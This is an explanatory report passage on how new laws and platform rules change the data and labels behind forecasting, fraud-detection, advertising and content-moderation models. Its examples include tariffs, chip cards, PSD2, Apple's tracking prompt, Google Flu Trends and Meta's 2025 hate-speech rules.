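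Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, estimates that Americans bought about 310,000 new electric cars in the second quarter of 2025, 438,000 in the third and 234,000 in the fourth. A forecast that repeated the previous quarter's figure would have been about 128,000 cars too low in the third quarter and 204,000 too high in the fourth. Sales in the last two quarters averaged 336,000, more than in the second quarter, which is consistent with a large shift in the timing of purchases.

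The sales figures don't show how much demand the credit had been supporting. The fourth-quarter slump reflects both buyers who had already bought and buyers who could no longer afford the car, and only later quarters can separate the two. The figures also don't show that any carmaker's forecast failed, because the deadline was public and a manufacturer could have planned for both the rush and the slump.

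### Container imports in 2025

For tariffs, outsiders can compare a published forecast with what happened. The National Retail Federation (NRF), the American retailers' trade association, publishes the monthly Global Port Tracker with the consultancy Hackett Associates. The report gives the number of loaded containers arriving at major US ports, in units equal to one 20-foot container (TEU), and forecasts arrivals for the months ahead.

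Tariff announcements in 2025 moved these imports between months far more than they changed the year's total. The Port of Los Angeles slumped in May after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs in April. In June its imports were 8% higher than a year earlier as companies hurried to beat the next deadlines (Rogelberg, 2025, *After widespread slowdown, Port of LA import surge is a sign*). Chain Store Age reported that July imports across the ports in the tracker were 20.1% above June's, ahead of tariffs due in August. The total for 2025 was 25.4 million TEU, only 0.3% below 2024's.

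A 2026 forecast based on the previous year's imports would have repeated these swings. Imports in June 2026 were 13.2% higher than in June 2025, when the tariffs had depressed them, and those in July 2026 were 3.9% lower than in July 2025, when the rush had raised them.

The forecasts for the end of 2025 were too low. In November, the tracker predicted 1.75 million TEU for December, according to the trade publication Mass Market Retailers. Growth rates in later reports imply that about 2 million arrived, so the one-month-ahead forecast was about an eighth too low.

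### A court ruling and a summer surge

In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the administration had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The administration replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which took effect in February. Importers knew the new tariff was due to end on 23 July, but not what would follow it.

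Mass Market Retailers' *Tariff uncertainty expected to weigh on U.S. container imports* reported that the tracker then forecast imports would stay below the previous year's level throughout the first half of 2026. Imports finished the half 1.1% above that level. The surge that began in May also surprised much of the industry, according to S&P Global's *US imports to hit record high in July amid pre-tariff push* (2026).

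The table follows the tracker's forecasts for three months of that summer, in millions of TEU.

| Forecast published in | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 2.19 | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| July | 2.47 | – | – |
| August | 2.21 | 2.22 | 2.16 |
| September | – | 2.29 | 2.31 |
| October | – | – | 2.28 |
| Final count | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.37 |

The figures come from Chain Store Age; S&P Global; NRF's *Import Cargo’s Early Peak Season is Winding Down* (2026) and *Import Cargo’s Peak Season Not Over Yet* (2026); gCaptain's *U.S. Container Imports Slow After Stronger-Than-Expected Summer* (2026); and Schuler's *U.S. Container Imports Hit 2026 High in September* (2026).

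The July forecast was 5% too low, then 7% too high, then 4% too low, all within three months. The actual counts changed much less than the forecasts. In July the forecasters expected a last rush before the deadline and then a decline, but imports kept rising after the new tariffs took effect on 24 July, and September was the busiest month of the year. The June forecast for September was 13% too low.

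Importers had bought early in case tariffs rose much further, but the increase was small, which is probably one reason they kept buying after 24 July. The Section 301 tariffs that replaced the old ones were 10% to 12.5%, so most importers faced an increase of no more than 2.5 percentage points. A model given only the effective date would have wrongly forecast a drop in buying after it.

Schuler reports that Hackett attributes the wave of imports from May to mid-October to the new tariffs. That explanation is convincing up to July but weaker afterwards, because importers could no longer avoid the tariffs once they had started, although some may have feared further increases. NRF itself blamed part of the shift on bad weather in China and on ships avoiding the Panama Canal, and said that consumers had kept buying. The early surge was also caused by a rise in fuel surcharges due on 1 July, which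 could add $300 to $400 to the cost of shipping a 40-foot container from Asia. That deadline fell about three weeks before the tariff deadline and gave importers the same incentive, so monthly data can't separate the two effects.

These forecasting errors are documented, but they may not have come from a model. The monthly releases don't describe how Hackett Associates makes its forecasts or how much each one relies on judgement.

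### What retailers could and couldn't forecast

Port statistics alone don't show that a company's forecasts failed. The Port of Los Angeles (2026) had its busiest June ever in 2026, with loaded imports up 13%, but a retailer that had ordered those containers months earlier knew they were coming. The retailer had to forecast whether customers would buy the goods and at what price, and the import figures from 2025 and 2026 don't measure how accurate any retailer's model was at that.

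*Moody's upgrades retail and apparel outlook as tariffs ease* (Ewen, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the rating agency Moody's raised its outlook for retail and clothing companies from negative to stable, citing lower tariff costs and steady employment. Moody's had expected the sector's operating earnings to be flat or fall by up to 2% in 2026, and now expected them to grow by up to 2% over the following 12 to 18 months. The revision doesn't measure the error in the earlier forecast, and tariffs were only one of the reasons for it.

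The court ruling created a further problem, because a refund changes the cost of something a company has already sold. Suppose a retailer imported a lamp for $100 in 2025, paid a $20 tariff and set its price to cover $120. If the government later returns the $20, the lamp cost $100, but the sales history still contains a price based on $120. A demand model should still use the price customers paid, but a profit-margin model should use the corrected cost, or it will learn that the retailer earned less on lamps than it did. National statisticians face a similar question, and BEA's *Frequently Asked Questions* has an entry on how the refunds enter the national accounts.

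By November 2026, retailers were shortening their buying cycles and looking for new suppliers, according to *On Election Day, retail experts say economic uncertainty is already reshaping prices* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026). A company that orders two months ahead instead of six has fewer possible tariff changes to predict before its goods arrive, but it also has less time to bring an order forward when the government announces a change.

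## Payment rules and fraud detection

Criminals respond to a new payment rule by changing how they steal, since a rule that blocks one method usually leaves others open. Criminologists call this displacement. It makes fraud harder for a bank's model to detect, because the types of fraud the model was trained to catch become rare while the bank still has few confirmed examples of their replacements.

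### How a model scores a payment

When a customer pays, the bank has a moment to approve or stop the payment. Its model estimates the probability p that the payment is fraudulent from inputs such as the amount, the hour, the payee, the customer's device and how the terminal read the card. If p is above a threshold, the bank stops the payment or asks the customer to confirm it.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a fraud costs C_FN and stopping an honest payment costs C_FP, the bank should stop a payment when

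p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP, which means p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm, a bank should flag payments with a fraud score above 1/11, or 9.1%. This threshold is right only while the model is well calibrated. If a new rule halves the odds of fraud on every payment, a payment that the old model scores at 9.1% has a true risk of 4.8%, and the bank should raise its threshold on the old scores to 16.7%.

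Fraud is also very rare. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that 0.015% of transactions on cards issued in the European Economic Area were fraudulent in the first half of 2023, or 150 in a million. Suppose a model catches 120 of those 150 and wrongly stops one honest payment in a thousand. It raises about 1,120 alerts, and 11% of them are real frauds. If a rule halves the number of frauds and the model still catches 80% of them, that share falls to 6%. Investigators have almost as many alerts to check, although the model ranks payments just as well.

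Fraud labels arrive late because the bank usually learns of a fraud only when the customer notices and complains. If the bank stops a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was legitimate. As a result, after criminals change their methods, the training data still reflect the old ones for some time.

### Chip cards in the United States

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code each time, which makes copying much less useful. The United States moved to chips partly because of the card networks' own rules. In 2011 and 2012, according to the Kansas City Fed, the networks announced that liability for fraud in in-person payments would shift from card issuers to merchants on 1 October 2015. In practice, the shift affected merchants who could not read chips.

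The next table compares 2015, when the new rule applied for only three months, with 2016. The 2015 shares by type of fraud come from Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*, and the other figures come from Federal Reserve slides. A basis point is a hundredth of a percent, so 12.17 basis points means $12.17 of fraud in every $10,000 spent.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
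|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud rate (basis points) | 12.17 | 9.34 |
| Remote fraud rate (basis points) | 15.45 | 18.71 |
| Counterfeit cards, share of card fraud | 44% | 35% |
| Use of a stolen card number, share of card fraud | 39% | 46% |
| Chip payments, share of in-person value | 3% | 27% |

Over a year, the fraud rate fell by 23% for in-person payments and rose by 21% for remote payments. A dollar spent remotely went from being 1.3 times as likely to be fraudulent as a dollar spent in a shop to being twice as likely. A bank could not correct for this by moving all its fraud scores in the same direction.

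The inputs that became less useful were probably signs of a copied card, such as a swipe far from the customer's home or two in-store purchases too far apart for one person to have made both. These signs don't help detect a thief who types a stolen number into a website. This is an inference from the mix of fraud, because the Federal Reserve counted frauds, not the errors of any bank's model.

The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that fraudulent credit card payments more than doubled, from 14.0 million in 2012 to 30.4 million in 2015, and that fraudulent debit card payments grew almost as fast, from 13.7 million to 28.7 million. Most of that rise came before the liability shift, so a model trained in 2012 would have been out of date even without it.

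Researchers also disagree about how far criminals moved online. The Kansas City Fed (2025) found no significant increase in the remote fraud rate on ordinary debit cards after 2015. It suggests criminals had little reason to move because they could still copy magnetic stripes and pay by swiping. The two findings are compatible if the increase was mainly on credit cards, but a comparison of two years is weak evidence of a lasting change.

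### Strong authentication in Europe

The European Union's revised payment services directive, PSD2, requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Customers have to prove who they are in two independent ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone, so a thief who has only the card number should be unable to make these payments.

The joint 2025 fraud report from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank covers 2022 to 2024, when the rule was already in force, so it cannot be used to compare fraud before and after. The alternative is to compare payments with and without the check. The Paypers reports that authenticated payments had lower fraud rates, most clearly for cards. Part of that gap may come from fraud moving to payments exempt from the rule, since A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests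 that criminals may exploit the exemptions.

Fraud changed form while the rule was in force. The EBA (2025) reports that total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though they stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Card fraud rose by 4% to €1.3 billion. Fraud by credit transfer rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, and this rise accounts for about €0.5 billion of the €0.7 billion increase. The two authorities conclude that authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that criminals increasingly manipulate customers into paying them.

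A manipulated customer uses the right phone, types the right password and passes every check. Suppose thieves with stolen details make 90 of every 100 fraudulent payments and manipulated customers make the other 10. Thieves pass the checks 5% of the time, manipulated customers always pass, and honest customers pass 99% of the time. Then 14.5% of fraudulent payments pass, and passing the checks cuts the odds of fraud by a factor of about 7. If the split becomes 50–50, 52.5% of fraudulent payments pass and the factor drops to about 1.9. A model fitted to the old mix would still treat passing the checks as strong evidence of honesty.

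A familiar device and a correct password would become less useful as signals in the same way. Here too the damage to models is inferred, because the authorities publish losses rather than model scores. Criminals might also have turned to manipulation without the rule.

### Reimbursement in the United Kingdom

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, as it is known in Britain, a criminal persuades the victim to make a transfer, perhaps by posing as the victim's bank. Gathergood, in *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent authorised push payments fraud*, cites about 185,000 cases and losses of just over £450 million in 2024.

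Until October 2024, a voluntary code covered refunds to fraud victims. Since then, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to reimburse eligible victims, and the sending and receiving firms share the liability (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). The receiving firm matters because the criminal needs an account there to collect the money.

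The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned a review from the consultancy Frontier Economics. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, Frontier estimates that losses over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The PSR adds that the policy prevented nearly 35,000 scams and that reimbursement across all claims rose from 54% to 65%.

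Losses had started to fall before the reimbursement rule took effect. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts them at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% lower than a year earlier. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that firms had been strengthening their controls since 2023, and that the rule was a significant reason but not the only one. Some of this was probably anticipation, since firms that expected to pay for scams had reason to improve their defences in advance. The regulator had also begun publishing fraud performance data in October 2023.

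The receiving firm's identity is the input most likely to have become less predictive for a sending bank's model. Before the rule, firms outside the 14 largest banking groups received fraudulent payments at 41 times the rate of those groups, measured by value. A model trained on data from that period would treat a transfer to a small firm as much riskier. But the PSR reports that the firms with the highest fraud levels before the rule improved most, so this gap has probably narrowed. No published figures compare a model's accuracy before and after the rule, and some of the fall in losses came from better detection.

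The rule may also have changed the labels. Victims who can expect their money back have more reason to report a scam, which would make the records more complete. But the PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* reports about 15% fewer claims between October 2024 and June 2025 than a year earlier, so any extra reporting was smaller than the fall in scams. The PSR found no evidence for some critics' prediction that customers would become reckless once they could expect a refund.

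### A Bitcoin classifier after a market closed

The best public measurement of a model failing after displacement comes from Bitcoin. The case illustrates the mechanism, but its trigger was the closure of a criminal market rather than a new rule.

*Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (Weber, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2019) released a dataset from Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It contains 203,769 Bitcoin transactions in 49 snapshots, about two weeks apart. Elliptic labelled 4,545 of them illicit and 42,019 licit according to who sent the money, and left the rest unlabelled. The researchers trained several models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best among the models using only the dataset's own features. Over the whole test period, 96% of the transactions it flagged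 were illicit, and it caught 67% of the illicit ones, for an F1 score of 0.79.

At snapshot 43 a dark market, a website selling illegal goods, suddenly closed, and every model performed poorly afterwards. *GuiltyWalker* (Oliveira, Torres and colleagues, 2021) reports that the random forest's F1 score never rose above 0.25 after the closure. Weber and colleagues also retrained a random forest after every snapshot, assuming the correct labels were available immediately. It still could not reliably find the new illicit transactions, so late labels were not the only problem.

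The 2019 paper does not name the market or explain why it closed. *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity* (Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues, 2026) dates the snapshots from 1 January 2016 to 2 October 2017, which puts snapshot 43 in mid-July 2017, about when the large market AlphaBay shut down. AlphaBay is therefore the likely cause, but only the dates support the link. After the shutdown, new registrations at a rival market, Hansa, rose eight-fold until the Dutch police, who were by then running the site, paused registration, according to *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) by IDPC, a network of drug-policy organisations.

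An F1 score also falls when fewer transactions are illicit, so the collapse could in principle be label shift. The overall scores imply that about 6% of the test transactions were illicit and that the model wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the licit ones. With error rates unchanged, F1 would drop to 0.25 only if fewer than 0.1% of transactions were illicit, which is less than one in an average snapshot of about 950 labelled transactions. The model must have been missing most of the new illicit transactions, which makes this concept shift.

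*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) supports this reading, finding that closures reduce dark market trading only temporarily, so most of the trade moves elsewhere. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, also describe the new illicit transactions as looking different from the old ones. They tested monitors that need no labels, and the main ones raised no alarm at the closure in any of 15 runs.

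Oliveira and colleagues recovered part of the loss. Their program starts at a transaction and walks backwards at random along the flow of money, looking for one already known to be illicit. The model receives the length of these walks and how often they reach an illicit transaction. This raised F1 after the closure by about 16 points on average, although performance on the last two snapshots stayed poor. No payments connect one snapshot to another, and each snapshot covers less than three hours. The walks therefore depend on labels for transactions at most three hours old, which an investigator would rarely have.

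A more basic flaw in the dataset is that it gives the model information about the future. Šafář and colleagues worked out what most of its anonymous inputs mean and found that many describe the whole history of a Bitcoin address, computed after the test period had ended. This affected the scores both before and after the closure, so it can't explain the drop, but it may have inflated the earlier scores and made the drop look larger. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026) show how large such inflation can be in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*. On an extended version of the dataset used to classify addresses, a random forest's F1 fell from 0.846 to 0.291 once the inputs and the test respected chronological order.

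The collapse probably had little to do with models memorising who sent the money and failing when those senders disappeared. *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (Uddin, 2026) tested this explanation on the extended dataset's transactions using PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model's top scores go to truly illicit transactions. A model that used only the senders' past records scored 0.340, against 0.986 for one with all the inputs. A model that used the transactions' own features still scored 0.883 when none of the sending addresses in the test had appeared in training.

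### What drift costs under anti-money-laundering rules

Cryptocurrency exchanges have to watch for money laundering. Missed cases lead to penalties, and false alarms take up investigators' time. In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) used the Elliptic data to estimate how much drift adds to these costs. They assumed that a missed illicit transaction is 10 or 25 times as costly as a false alarm, since real ratios are rarely public.

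A logistic model reached a PR-AUC of 0.77 on a random mix of old and new transactions. Trained on the first 34 snapshots and tested on the rest, it reached 0.36, and its errors cost about twice as much. XGBoost, a more flexible model, scored 0.978 in the random test, but in the forward test its errors cost almost the same as the logistic model's, 7,521 units against 7,579 at the higher ratio.

They then simulated an exchange that retrains regularly. For each snapshot, they trained the model on the previous ten, chose the lowest-cost threshold for those ten and applied it to the new one. On average, a snapshot's cost was 1.97 times that of the best threshold in hindsight at the lower ratio, and 2.23 times at the higher one. Total cost exceeded the hindsight figure by less, 51% and 75%, because the largest relative excesses came in periods when the hindsight cost was small. Resetting the threshold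 on the latest two to seven snapshots did not close the gap.

The hindsight threshold is fitted to the same transactions used to judge it, so it would beat any threshold chosen in advance even without drift. The figures therefore somewhat overstate the effect of drift. The flaw that Šafář and colleagues found biases the figures in the opposite direction, because a real exchange would not have had the leaked information.

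Bhatt and Sharma blame badly set thresholds more than declining accuracy, but their results show both. AUC fell from 0.966 on the random test to 0.892 on the forward test, so the share of illicit–licit pairs the model ranked in the wrong order rose from 3% to 11%. They also found that the best threshold tended to be lower when illicit transactions were rarer. Under pure label shift, the best threshold on a fixed model's scores would instead rise, as in the bank example, so the lower threshold suggests that the remaining illicit transactions were harder to recognise.

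The study does not tie this drift to a particular rule, but it does show how a rule could make a deployed system wrong without any distribution shift. If a regulator raised the penalty for missed laundering so that the cost ratio went from 10 to 25, the best threshold for a well-calibrated model would fall from 9.1% to 3.8% on the day the penalty took effect, even if the transactions and scores stayed the same.

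## Platform rule changes: advertising, search and content moderation

Private companies also make rules that change data. Apple decides what iPhone apps can find out about their users, Google decides what people see when they search, and Meta decides what people can post on Facebook and Instagram. A model built on data from these services depends on these decisions much as a credit score depends on credit reporting law.

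Platforms often give less notice than legislatures. The European Union adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Apple announced its tracking rule in 2020, clarified the details slowly, and began applying it on 25 April 2021. When Meta rewrote its hate speech rules on 7 January 2025, the change took effect immediately worldwide, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025). The Center, a campaign group, complained that Meta had not adequately explained the reasons for its changes or how it would make them.

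Platforms can also enforce their rules more evenly than governments. An app had to show Apple's permission prompt to stay in the App Store, while many websites were slow to comply with the GDPR. When a rule applies worldwide, researchers have no unaffected country to use as a comparison, so they have to compare platforms, or companies that depend on the platform to different degrees.

### The labels Apple's prompt removed

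Until April 2021, apps could read every iPhone's advertising identifier by default, which let companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Meta's models used the resulting data on what people did in other apps to choose whom to show an ad. Meta also used the identifier to connect ads to sales. If someone tapped an Instagram ad for shoes and bought a pair in the shop's app, the shop sent Meta the identifier along with the purchase, and Meta recorded that the ad had worked.

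Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule requires an app to ask before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. Press reports cited in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) suggest that 80% to 85% of users who saw the prompt refused. Meta could still show them ads but could no longer link the ads to what they bought elsewhere.

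A model that predicts who will buy after seeing an ad uses purchases as its labels. Suppose 1,000 iPhone users and 1,000 Android users click on an ad, and 20 people in each group buy. If 80% of the iPhone users refuse tracking, buyers and non-buyers alike, and the system counts a purchase it can't link to the ad as no purchase, the data will contain 4 sales to iPhone users and 20 to Android users. A model trained on these data would rate iPhone users one-fifth as likely to buy as Android users and steer ads away from them. This is measurement shift, as in the credit reports of borrowers in forbearance.

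Leaving out everyone who refused tracking avoids that error but creates another, because those who agree are not a random sample. Suppose the 200 iPhone users who agreed buy at a rate of 3% and the 800 who refused buy at 1.75%. The overall rate is still 2%, but a model trained only on those who agreed would estimate 3%. The bias could also run the other way, and there is no way to tell which from the remaining data, because the refusers' purchases are missing.

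Meta responded by replacing the missing purchases with "modeled" ones, which are estimates, so some of the labels an advertiser receives are another model's predictions. Apple offered app developers a substitute that reports only totals. Ayala-Gómez, Horppu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Show me the Money* that an app gives each new user a whole number, the conversion value, and Apple reports how many installs with each value came from each campaign.

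Suppose a game assigns the value 0 to players who spend nothing, 1 to small spenders, who average $3, and 2 to large spenders, who average $30. A campaign that brings in 900 players with value 0, 80 with value 1 and 20 with value 2 has earned about $840. The developer can still compare campaigns this way, but no longer knows which campaign brought in which player. The developer also has to average spending across all players, so the estimate will be wrong if one campaign's large spenders spend more than another's.

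### How much advertisers and Meta lost

Aridor and colleagues found that the cost of each recorded purchase from Meta ads rose by about 50% after Apple's rule took effect on 25 April. About half of that rise came suddenly some six weeks later, because people were slow to install the new version of Apple's operating system until Apple began urging them to in June. A deployer who split the data at the official date would have put several weeks of data that mostly reflected the old conditions in the post-change set.

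That 50% combines lost sales with sales that happened but Meta could no longer record. To separate them, the study looked at clicks, which Meta can count on its own services whether or not the user allows tracking. It compared campaigns aimed at purchases elsewhere, which relied on the lost data, with the same advertisers' campaigns aimed at clicks, which did not. The two had followed similar trends before the rule. Afterwards, the click rate of the purchase campaigns fell by 0.52 percentage points relative to the click campaigns, or 37% of the earlier rate of 1.4%. This is good evidence that targeting itself got worse, although it does not directly measure lost sales.

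*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, by Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, measured the cost of winning customers more directly, through an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. It estimated that the median cost of gaining one extra customer would rise by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, if advertisers could no longer use data from other sites and apps to decide who sees their ads. The experiment was randomised and included more than 70,000 advertisers, so it is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But Aridor and colleagues point out that the estimate probably overstates the effect of Apple's rule, because Meta kept improving its targeting with the data it had left.

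Estimates of lost sales are less certain. In the 2024 version of their paper, Aridor and colleagues report that online shops that relied more on Meta lost 39% of their revenue relative to other shops. The version accepted by *Management Science* (Aridor and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 8% to 40%, depending on the method. The upper figure is hard to accept because the median shop in the data got about 1% of its revenue from visits that came through Meta, and the average shop about 4%. A 39% loss would make sense only if Meta's ads brought in many customers whom the records credit to other sources. That is possible, because the records credit only the last site a customer came from. But online shopping was also settling down after the pandemic, which may have hurt shops that advertised heavily on Facebook more than others.

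In February 2022, Meta forecast that Apple's changes would reduce its revenue that year by "on the order of $10 billion" (Fortune, 2022), or about 9% of the $115 billion it had earned from ads in 2021. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told investors that ads had become less accurate and their results harder to measure, according to MacTrast. Meta had reason to blame Apple for a bad quarter. *Digital Platforms Implement Privacy Centric Policies* (Kesler, 2022) later described the forecast $10 billion as revenue Facebook had lost. It also cites app developers who reported falls of at least 15% to 20%.

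### Fewer people, but easier to track

A consent rule doesn't always make prediction harder. Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a company that places ads on travel websites. When someone searches for a flight or hotel, the company's model estimates the probability that they will buy on that website. It then shows competitors' ads to people who seem unlikely to buy there. Under the GDPR, visitors who refused consent disappeared from the company's data.

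One study of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) compared travel sites in five large European countries with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018. The law reduced the number of cookies, the small files that identify a browser, by about 12.5%, but the remaining visitors were easier to track. Before the law, about 6% of cookies on European sites appeared again four weeks later. The law raised that share by about 8%, or half a percentage point.

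They give two explanations. People may agree to tracking on sites they trust and use often, which leaves more regular customers in the data. The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that many people had protected their privacy by deleting or blocking cookies. Suppose someone compares flights on Monday, deletes the cookies and buys a ticket on Tuesday. The company records two people, one who looked and never bought and one who bought on the first visit, so Monday's search is wrongly labeled as not leading to a purchase. If the same person refuses consent instead, both records disappear and the remaining data are cleaner.

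The company's model still ranked buyers above non-buyers about as well as before. Its AUC, which measures this ranking ability, rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. However, the share of searches that led to a purchase rose while the model's average predicted probability barely changed, so the model underestimated purchases. Its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, also rose.

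That last result looks worse than it is. Suppose a model gives every search a 10% chance of a purchase, and the true rate rises from 10% to 12%. The mean squared error rises from 0.090 to 0.106, and correcting the model's prediction to 12% would only lower it to 0.1056. Nearly all the increase comes from purchases being less rare, which makes outcomes harder to predict. A monitor that tracks only squared error would raise an alarm even though recalibration would barely reduce the error.

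Clicks on the company's ads fell by 13.5%, but advertisers gradually raised their bids by about 12%, and the fall in the company's revenue was not statistically significant. The study covers only about two months after the law took effect, and some websites had not complied.

Meta probably did worse than the travel company mainly because it still had to choose ads for iPhone users who refused, and it could not see their purchases. The travel company stopped showing ads to people who refused, so its model no longer had to make predictions about them. The share of people who refused was also much larger under Apple's rule.

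Any figure based on tracking can miss people who aren't counted. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study by Goldberg and colleagues, who found that page views and online revenue in Adobe's website analytics data were both 12% lower after the GDPR. Part of that drop may come from visitors who browsed and bought as usual but were not tracked.

### Google Flu Trends

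The best-known case of a platform changing its own data is Google Flu Trends, a now-closed service that used searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its developers built it to predict figures that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with a delay. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. According to Lazer, a political scientist who studied the failure, it had overshot that winter's peak by 130% and had been too high for three years.

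In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) attributed Google Flu Trends' overestimates to two causes. One was what they called "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace ordinary data collection rather than add to it. The other was that Google kept changing its search service. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Someone with a cold might follow a suggestion and search for flu treatments. The model had learned how many flu searches went with a given number of sick people, so the extra searches raised its flu estimates.

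Google had changed a product, not a rule that users had to obey, but the result for the model was still measurement shift.

The explanation was disputed, and many people blamed news coverage of a severe flu season, which could have led worried but healthy people to search. Lazer and colleagues accepted that this might have contributed, but argued that one winter's panic could not explain several years of overestimates. Their own evidence was circumstantial, because Google had not published the model's full list of search terms and outsiders could not check which of those searches had increased after each change. In a reply to critics later in 2014, Lazer and colleagues also stressed that such problems were not inherent in all work with big data.

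Google could probably have avoided much of the error in its flu estimates. Lazer and colleagues got substantially better results by combining those estimates with the CDC's delayed figures, and recalibrating as new figures arrived, than by using either source alone. If an estimate turns out to have been 2.3 times the CDC's figure, a forecaster can divide the next one by 2.3 without knowing how search suggestions affected it. This correction works only while the error changes slowly, and it has to be repeated because another product change could alter the ratio.

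### When the platform redefines the label

In content moderation, the model predicts whether a post breaks the platform's rules, so changing the rules changes the correct answers. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the usual process, in which people label posts according to written guidelines and developers train a model on the labels. The model learns the guidelines only through these labels, so editing the guidelines alone doesn't change what the model does.

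Meta's 2025 rewrite of its hate speech rules caused concept shift by changing the correct label for many posts. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Meta now allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". CNN (2025) reports that Meta also allows arguments for limiting military, police and teaching jobs by gender, and no longer bans statements that a protected group doesn't exist. A model trained on 2024 decisions would keep flagging such posts. The inputs may also shift, since people are likely to post more of what is now allowed.

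After a rule change, a platform doesn't have to relabel every post. If it only loosens a rule, posts that were already allowed stay allowed, so moderators need to review only the posts labelled as violations. If it only tightens a rule, they need to review only the allowed posts. Many posts that broke Meta's old rules also still break the new ones. Fortune (2025) reports that Meta still bans blackface and Holocaust denial. Meta also deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion", but that statement gave a reason for the old rule and did not define a violation, so deleting it doesn't change any label by itself.

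The test data need relabelling too. If 20% of the correct labels change, a model that follows the new rules perfectly scores 80% on the old test set, while one that follows the old rules perfectly scores 100%. Some model inputs also depend on decisions made under the old rules. For example, a count of a person's past violations would still include posts that are now allowed.

No public data show how well Meta's own models performed after the rules changed. Any change in the number of posts Meta removed would be hard to interpret, because the company also said it would stop relying on automated systems to flag every piece of content, according to the digital rights group EFF. Researchers have therefore used experiments to study rule changes.

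### Experiments with changed moderation rules

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule change at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. Moderators sorted 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women into four levels of risk. The researchers then added four exemptions, including one for posts that describe one person truthfully without generalising to all men or women. This changed the labels of 10,000 posts while their content stayed the same.

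A model fine-tuned for the task had an average precision of 77.2% and recall of 76.6% under the original rules, and 65.1% and 65.6% under the new ones. That is about what one would expect if it had kept making its old decisions. Four-fifths of the posts kept the same label. A model that was right on 77% of those would be right on about 62% of all posts, plus a few others where its old mistake happened to match the new label.

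The team's own system lost little accuracy, falling from 84.6% and 83.9% to 82.9% and 82.8%. It compares each new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and finds the 16 most similar. Each one that is similar enough votes for its current label. After a rule change, moderators find the affected cases by searching for keywords and for posts similar to a few examples, then correct their labels without changing the model.

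The comparison probably favours this system, because its library contained the corrected labels and the fine-tuned model seems not to have been trained on them. The system also needs a large library. With 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, its average F1 score under the original rules fell from 83.8% to 64.0%.

Another approach is to give a language model the written rules and ask it to apply them. The rules can then be changed in minutes, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose. But Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that a written policy alone can't fully govern how a model behaves. In the Xiaohongshu experiment, a general model given the rules without any examples lost only about four points when the rules changed, but it started at about 50% and remained far worse than the outdated fine-tuned model.

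*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested whether two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, would follow a new policy that conflicted with their default decisions. Each model decided whether to remove or allow 500 posts, first without a policy and then with a looser or a stricter one. On hate speech, the new policies changed 48% to 73% of the decisions that the study counted as conflicts. Fine-tuning on 1,500 examples seemed to lower that share in three of four cases. Under the stricter policy, it fell to 21% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

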